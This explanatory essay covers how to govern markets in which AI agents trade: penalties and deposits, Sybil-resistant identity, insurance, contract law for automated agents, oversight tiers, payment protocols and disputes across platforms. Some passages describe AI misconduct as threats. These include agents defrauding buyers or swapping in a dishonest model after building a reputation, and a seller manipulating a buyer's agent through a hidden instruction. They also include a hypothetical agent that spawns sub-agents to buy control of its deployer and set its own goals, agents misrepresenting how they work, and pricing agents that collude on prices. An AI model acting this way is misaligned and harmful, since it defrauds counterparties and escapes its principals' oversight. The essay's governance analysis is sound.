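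A market could combine the two approaches by letting software adjust rules within limits that people set. For example, software might set the compensation for late delivery between $50 and $150, while only people could change those limits, the target or the voting rules. The software could also suspend a suspicious type of trade for 24 hours, and trading would then resume unless a human board extended the ban. The board should check who gained from each suspension, because a seller that learned how to trigger one could shut its rivals out for a day.

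## Identity, liability and enforcement across platforms

A penalty deters only those who cannot easily escape it. Suppose the platform suspends the seller agent in the computing deal for supplying a slower chip than it promised. The agent's owner can start the same program under a new name and be selling again within minutes.

### The most that an agent can lose

An agent that can walk away will accept a penalty only if that costs less than leaving. Leaving costs it

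L = B + R + C

where B is the deposit it forfeits, R is the extra profit its old reputation would have earned, and C is the cost of a new identity. With $100, $80 and $10, L is $190. In the earlier example, where the slower chip saves the seller $60 and the platform catches one substitution in five, deterrence takes $300. The platform can announce a fine of that size, but the seller will abandon its name and lose $190 instead. Its expected loss is 0.2 × $190 = $38, so cheating still earns it $22 on average.

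The platform could raise the deposit by $110, catch about 32% of substitutions instead of 20%, or limit the seller to orders small enough that cheating saves less than $38.

The shortfall is much larger if one deposit covers many contracts. A seller with 20 open orders could save $1,200 by supplying the slower chip for all of them, and would lose only $190 even if the platform were certain to catch it. Deposits therefore have to grow with the value of a seller's open contracts.

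Relying on reputation also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because R is large only if buyers treat them worse than established sellers. Otherwise a new name would be as good as the old one. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises an analysis by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, who found that when names are easy to obtain, a market has to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient because many of them are honest. Their solution is a free name that its holder cannot replace, and they showed how to implement it with standard cryptography.

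### Who vouches for an identity?

Somebody still has to ensure that each principal gets only one such name. John Douceur showed that, except under unrealistic assumptions, a system without a central authority to vouch for identities cannot prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party pretends to be many.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes at most one root credential for each human principal. Every agent would carry a link to its principal, so others could check whether several agents belong to the same person. If 50 agents praised a seller and all belonged to the seller's owner, buyers could ignore the praise.

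*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that some existing methods can prove an account belongs to a unique human, but they don't transfer to agents, which have no bodies and can be copied with almost no effort. A market that counts principals avoids this problem because it does not need to decide whether two copies of a program are one agent or two.

A market can also limit the damage from fake identities without detecting them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) represents trust as a network in which each agent extends limited credit to others. A payment goes through only if a path of unused credit connects the payer to the seller, and the payment reserves the credit along that path. If honest agents have extended a total of $200 of credit to a fraudster's agents, they have at most $200 at risk, whether the fraudster runs one identity or 10,000. However, an honest newcomer presumably can't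 sell anything until another agent extends it credit.

An agent's past behaviour may not predict its future behaviour, even if it keeps the same name. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classic reputation systems do not directly address changes to an agent's code. A seller could build a good record with a careful model and then switch to a dishonest one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists such swaps as a threat, along with owners who disclaim responsibility for their agents. If the record belongs to the principal, the principal can't escape the consequences by swapping models, but buyers may still lose money before the record reflects the dishonesty.

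In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call a link between an agent's actions and a human "thin" identity. They argue that the law needs this link but that it isn't enough, because the human may be dead, unable to pay or outside the court's jurisdiction, and even a careful one can't supervise every decision. They compare this to a shop employee who commits murder, where punishing only the employer would make little sense. Punishing an AI agent directly requires "thick" identity, which divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, because a penalty on the wrong unit won't deter the one responsible.

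Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. An A-corp could own property and make contracts, and its acts would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate. Agents would need the A-corp's money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would go broke, and Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents and to avoid harm because paying damages would use up resources they need.

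Nobody has tested these predictions, and they depend on agents having stable long-term goals. An A-corp could also run into the limit on penalties. If it owns only $190, it has no more to lose than the seller above, unless the law requires minimum capital or lets victims claim from its owners. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. In the computing market, where the owner keeps the $60, thin identity would probably be enough for most cases.

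### Deposits, insurance and the principal's money

| Remedy | If the agent disappears | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One lasting identity per principal | the bad record stays with the principal | somebody must verify identities |
| Larger deposit | the platform already holds the money | ties up honest sellers' money |
| Insurance | the insurer can still pay the buyer | insurers have little data on losses |
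| Liability of the principal | the buyer can sue the principal | a lawsuit may cost more than the loss |

Insurance can be much cheaper than deposits for honest sellers. If 1% of deliveries fail and each failure costs $300, insurance costs about $3 per delivery plus the insurer's expenses. A seller with 20 contracts would pay a little over $60 instead of locking up $6,000 in deposits.

But compensating the buyer does not deter the seller. A seller that cheats and abandons its name leaves the insurer to pay the claim, and it can cheat again under a new name unless its next premium reflects the earlier fraud. Insurers therefore need sellers to have lasting identities as much as platforms do. Insurers may also refuse to cover deliberate fraud, the risk buyers most want to insure against.

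Insurance for agents is also difficult to price. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that proposals for insuring agents generally leave out the loss model, which would estimate expected losses from how an agent behaves and where its owner uses it. Losses may come all at once. If 500 insured sellers use the same model and an update makes it miss deadlines, the insurer could face 500 claims on the same day.

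*The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends relying first on the liability of an agent's human sponsor, then moving gradually towards insurance and deposits. It objects to permanent sponsor liability because sponsors would control their agents tightly to limit what they might owe. In a market with badly supervised agents, however, tighter control would be an advantage.

A more practical weakness of sponsor liability is that victims often won't collect. Suppose the platform can take $190 from the seller directly but needs another $110 to deter it. If buyers collect from principals only half the time, the principal must owe $220 to make up that $110 on average. No buyer would bother to sue over a purchase of a few cents.

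### What the law says about agents' contracts

The law already treats many contracts between software agents as binding. Ohio's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms. Nearly every US state has enacted the uniform act. The United Nations also recognised automated contracting in a 2005 convention on electronic communications.

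In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which covers systems whose output is unpredictable as well as those that follow fixed rules. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Its main provisions are:

- **Validity (article 5):** a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed what the system did.
- **Code (article 6):** a contract is not invalid solely because its terms are in computer code.
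- **Attribution (article 7):** the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.
- **Unexpected actions (article 8, optional):** the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.
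- **Compliance (article 10):** using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from following the law.

Under these provisions, when the agent in the earlier example accepts an offer at $500 despite its principal's limit of $400, the acceptance counts as the principal's act. A seller that had no way of knowing about the limit can probably hold the principal to the acceptance, although other rules of contract law, such as those on mistake, may still apply. If the agent had agreed to pay $50,000 for the same hours, the seller should have realised that something was wrong, and article 8 would probably prevent it from relying on the acceptance. The same applies to a seller that manipulated the buyer's agent with a hidden instruction.

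Article 8 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, so a platform could presumably exclude it in its terms of service. According to UNCITRAL's guide to the model law, platform rules can govern attribution if both parties have agreed to them. A principal that signs up without reading the terms could therefore lose its best protection against manipulation.

The guide treats automated systems as tools with no legal personality, so every action must be attributed to a person. If it isn't clear which person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited. The person to whom an action is attributed may not be the one who finally bears the loss. For example, a buyer whose agent made a bad purchase because of a software fault may owe the seller but have a separate claim against the software's developer.

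US law takes a similar view of responsibility. An agent may have a wallet, but it cannot be legally responsible for the harm it causes, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the person who directs an agent to enter a password-protected website is the one responsible, as PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reports. The ruling concerns website access and does not determine who must pay for a bad purchase.

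Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents cause harm together. Tomašev and colleagues propose treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. Franklin and Rachman (2026) discuss the underlying idea of group agency with the philosopher Christian List in *Q&A*. The comparison with a company works best for a lasting group that has its own property. If ten agents with different owners coordinate for an hour and then separate, a court would still have to decide which owners pay and how much.

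### Identifiers, credentials and oversight

Tomašev and colleagues would build identity into the market's infrastructure. Each agent could have a decentralised identifier, which it or its owner controls with cryptographic keys and can use on any platform. Marketplaces and other issuers would sign credentials, such as a statement that a seller had completed 200 deliveries, and a buyer agent on another platform could check the signature. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that broke the rules. The law might also forbid trade with unregistered agents.

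The owner of a portable identifier can still discard it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend one type of identifier for temporary agents because anyone can create it from a cryptographic key without registering it anywhere. Similarly, an agent can show its good credentials and hide its bad ones. A market could respond by requiring every seller to show a current certificate of good standing. A seller that lost its certificate would have to stop trading and could not resume under a new name unless the issuer gave it another certificate.

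The issuer could require proof of personhood to prevent one person from collecting several certificates. Tomašev and colleagues describe two methods. BrightID verifies people through their connections to people it has already verified, while Worldcoin scans the iris. Both establish that someone is a distinct human, but a fraudster could still pay strangers to lend their credentials. Companies also need a different kind of check, because a company with 1,000 employees is still one principal.

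Zero-knowledge proofs would protect some of the privacy that identity checks threaten, because they let an agent prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A buyer agent could prove that it can afford $500 without disclosing its budget, so the seller could not raise the price to match. These proofs can also keep observers from linking an agent's deals over time, but reputation depends on those links. Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable names offer a compromise, since a market can link deals to a name without publishing whose it is.

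Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of oversight. AI overseers would watch the market in real time, automated adjudicators would freeze suspicious accounts or payments and collect evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. In the computing deal, an overseer might notice that several buyers' jobs were running slowly, and an adjudicator could then hold the seller's payments until the chip was carefully tested. The tiers would rely on tamper-proof records of what agents did. These records would help investigators, but they could still contain false reports of delivery.

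No one has tried the whole system in a market. Tomašev and colleagues themselves recommend limited pilots supervised by a regulator, such as one that manages energy on a university campus.

### Six gates between the agent and human economies

In *Governing AI Economic Agency*, Donnat starts from the boundary between the agent economy and the human economy. Agents cross it at six gates, which regulators or companies can open, close or make conditional.

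| Gate | What it governs | Example for a seller of computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | whether commitments bind and who answers for them | its promise binds its owner |
| Financial | payments, accounts, trading and credit | it receives $500 |
| Digital | platforms, communications and data | it lists its hours on a marketplace |
| Physical | action in the physical world | it sends a robot to repair a machine |
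| Resources | scarce inputs, mainly computing power and energy | it rents more machines |
| Labour market | offering services and accepting tasks | it takes on a human customer's project |

Donnat treats the legal gate as logically prior to the others because it is mainly constitutive, meaning that it determines what counts as a contract, an owner or a party.

Each gate's conditions can depend on the agent. Donnat divides autonomy into eight functions: perception, modelling, planning, decision-making, execution, orchestration, memory and learning. Orchestration is the ability to create or coordinate other agents. Under one sample policy, an agent with high orchestration autonomy could make ordinary payments but would need a verified human to approve any share trade or use of credit. Under another, an agent that plans and executes tasks independently would need its principal's approval for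 each job it accepts.

The orchestration policy responds to an extreme scenario in which a company tells an agent to make a profit and leaves the legal, financial and resource gates open. The agent creates many sub-agents, uses their earnings to obtain credit and buys a majority stake in the company that deployed it. The agent could then set its own goals. Restricting credit for agents that can create others would stop this sequence early.

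In a second, more realistic scenario, a small firm uses an agent to trade shares within fixed limits. Competition leads the firm to remove the limits and let the agent trade derivatives. Separately, the law begins to let agents make binding financial commitments, and clearing houses begin to accept their orders directly. Either set of changes might be manageable alone, but together they let the agent create obligations faster than people can check them. A default could then spread to firms that never knew they were dealing with an agent.

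Gates could also make sanctions harder to escape. If a payment provider checks principals and refuses the seller's owner, it stops every agent the owner runs, including any with new names. This works only if other providers also refuse the owner, and it gives providers a lot of power over people a monitor has wrongly accused.

Donnat acknowledges that enforcement is unsolved. Agents may misrepresent how they work, and nobody has translated levels such as "high autonomy" into something a gate can verify. The framework also rests on scenarios rather than experiments. It may be most useful for getting regulators to ask how agents have changed before opening a gate to them.

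### What agent commerce systems leave out

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank can see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, which may be one reason for the blocking.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates to record what a user has authorised. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) examines a gap between these mandates and the signatures that move money from crypto wallets. If nothing links the signature to a mandate, a wallet can produce a valid signature for a purchase the user never approved.

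Four current systems cover different parts of a transaction:

| System | Main functions | What a market would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | records the principal's authorisation | tests of what the seller delivered, and penalties |
| x402 | pays for individual requests | a link to the responsible principal, and escrow for slow deliveries |
| ERC-8004 | registers agents, ratings and outside validations | formal admission, proof of separate owners, and appeals |
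| OKX's payments protocol | supports negotiation, billing and escrow | a way to penalise agents outside OKX |

The table's description of OKX's protocol comes from *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce. The Linux Foundation took over x402 in July 2026, and developers are building some of the missing functions on top of it. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), for example, proposes a layer for refunds and delayed delivery. The computing deal would need such a layer because the buyer pays for hours that it will use over several days.

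ERC-8004 comes closest to a record that agents can carry between markets. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) finds that agents may exclude another agent that has a poor reputation, but that the standard has no formal admission procedure, no voting and no way to refer a case to a human. *Toward Web 4.0* reports the most serious omission for deterrence, which is that no current standard guarantees that seemingly separate agents have separate operators.

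Existing functions may also fail when agents combine them. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) tested whether individually valid steps could together violate a protocol's goals, for example by letting one payment take effect twice. It found 40 previously undocumented issues in four protocols: 13 in x402, 12 in MPP, 10 in AP2 and 5 in ACP. These are inconsistencies in the specifications and models, and the analysis did not demonstrate attacks on live systems.

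The Legal Context Protocol, a new open standard, records the terms an agent accepts before a purchase and blocks higher-risk choices until a person approves them, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). A shared record would prevent arguments about what the agents agreed to, but somebody with authority over both parties would still have to decide whether the seller kept the agreement, such as by supplying the right chip.

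### When two platforms disagree

Such an authority may not exist if the parties use different platforms. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes across platforms.

Suppose the seller trades through platform A, which holds its $100 deposit, and the buyer trades through platform B, which holds the $500 payment. A checking service certified by A records access at 11:58. B's service records it at 12:10, perhaps because it tests whether a job runs and not just whether the buyer can log in. The seller was on time under A's rules but late under B's, so B deducts $50 from the payment. Each platform has applied its rules correctly. The seller can complain to A, but A has no power over the money B holds.

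Baronchelli also raises the possibility that when thousands of agents bargain, they may settle on prices and standard terms that no principal chose. For example, each purchase may be properly authorised even though the pricing agents have learned to keep prices high. A buyer harmed by those prices may have no breach of contract to complain about and no obvious person to blame.

Competition between platforms is one possible remedy. A platform that treats outsiders unfairly may lose customers, and competing operators can try different rules. However, people are unlikely to leave a bad platform if they don't realise it is bad, and the participants in Project Deal did not notice when a weaker model represented them. Platforms may also compete for sellers by being lenient, and a seller expelled from one platform can take its fees to another. MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* (2026)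 describes Project NANDA, which is developing registries and identity systems to keep the network of agents open. Portable identities would make it easier for users to leave a dominant platform, but they would help platforms enforce each other's expulsions only if the platforms shared and checked those decisions.

Shared arbitration suits the dispute over the $50 better. Platforms A and B could agree in advance on which checking services to trust, which clock to use and who hears disputes. Each could pay into a fund from which the arbitrator compensates winners. Card networks already have similar common rules for disputed payments, which bind the banks on both sides. Arbitration also works across borders, because more than 170 countries have joined a convention under which their courts enforce foreign awards.

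Common contract terms would make this easier. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of such terms for the European Law Institute, which had not yet approved the May 2026 version. But a large platform may refuse to join a scheme that could rule against it. An arbitrator may also favour the platforms that send it cases over a seller that appears only once.

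Governments can require platforms to join and can make identity checks a condition of access to payment systems. They can also investigate prices across a whole market and protect people who have no agent in it. But regulation is slower than software and usually applies only within one jurisdiction, and an international regulator is unlikely to appear soon. A June document from UNCITRAL (2026) describes a proposal by the United Arab Emirates and Spain for a digital trade model law that takes account of platforms, but notes that the commission's work does not extend to regulating them.

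Dividing the work among institutions seems better than choosing one remedy. Platforms can compete on fees and services, a shared arbitrator can decide contract disputes, and governments can require membership and deal with collusion. This would be close to the arrangement Baronchelli favours, in which different institutions hold different powers. It would still leave out most x402 payments, which are worth less than a hearing would cost. For those, platforms could split disputed amounts by a fixed formula and investigate only when the same principal keeps appearing in disputes.
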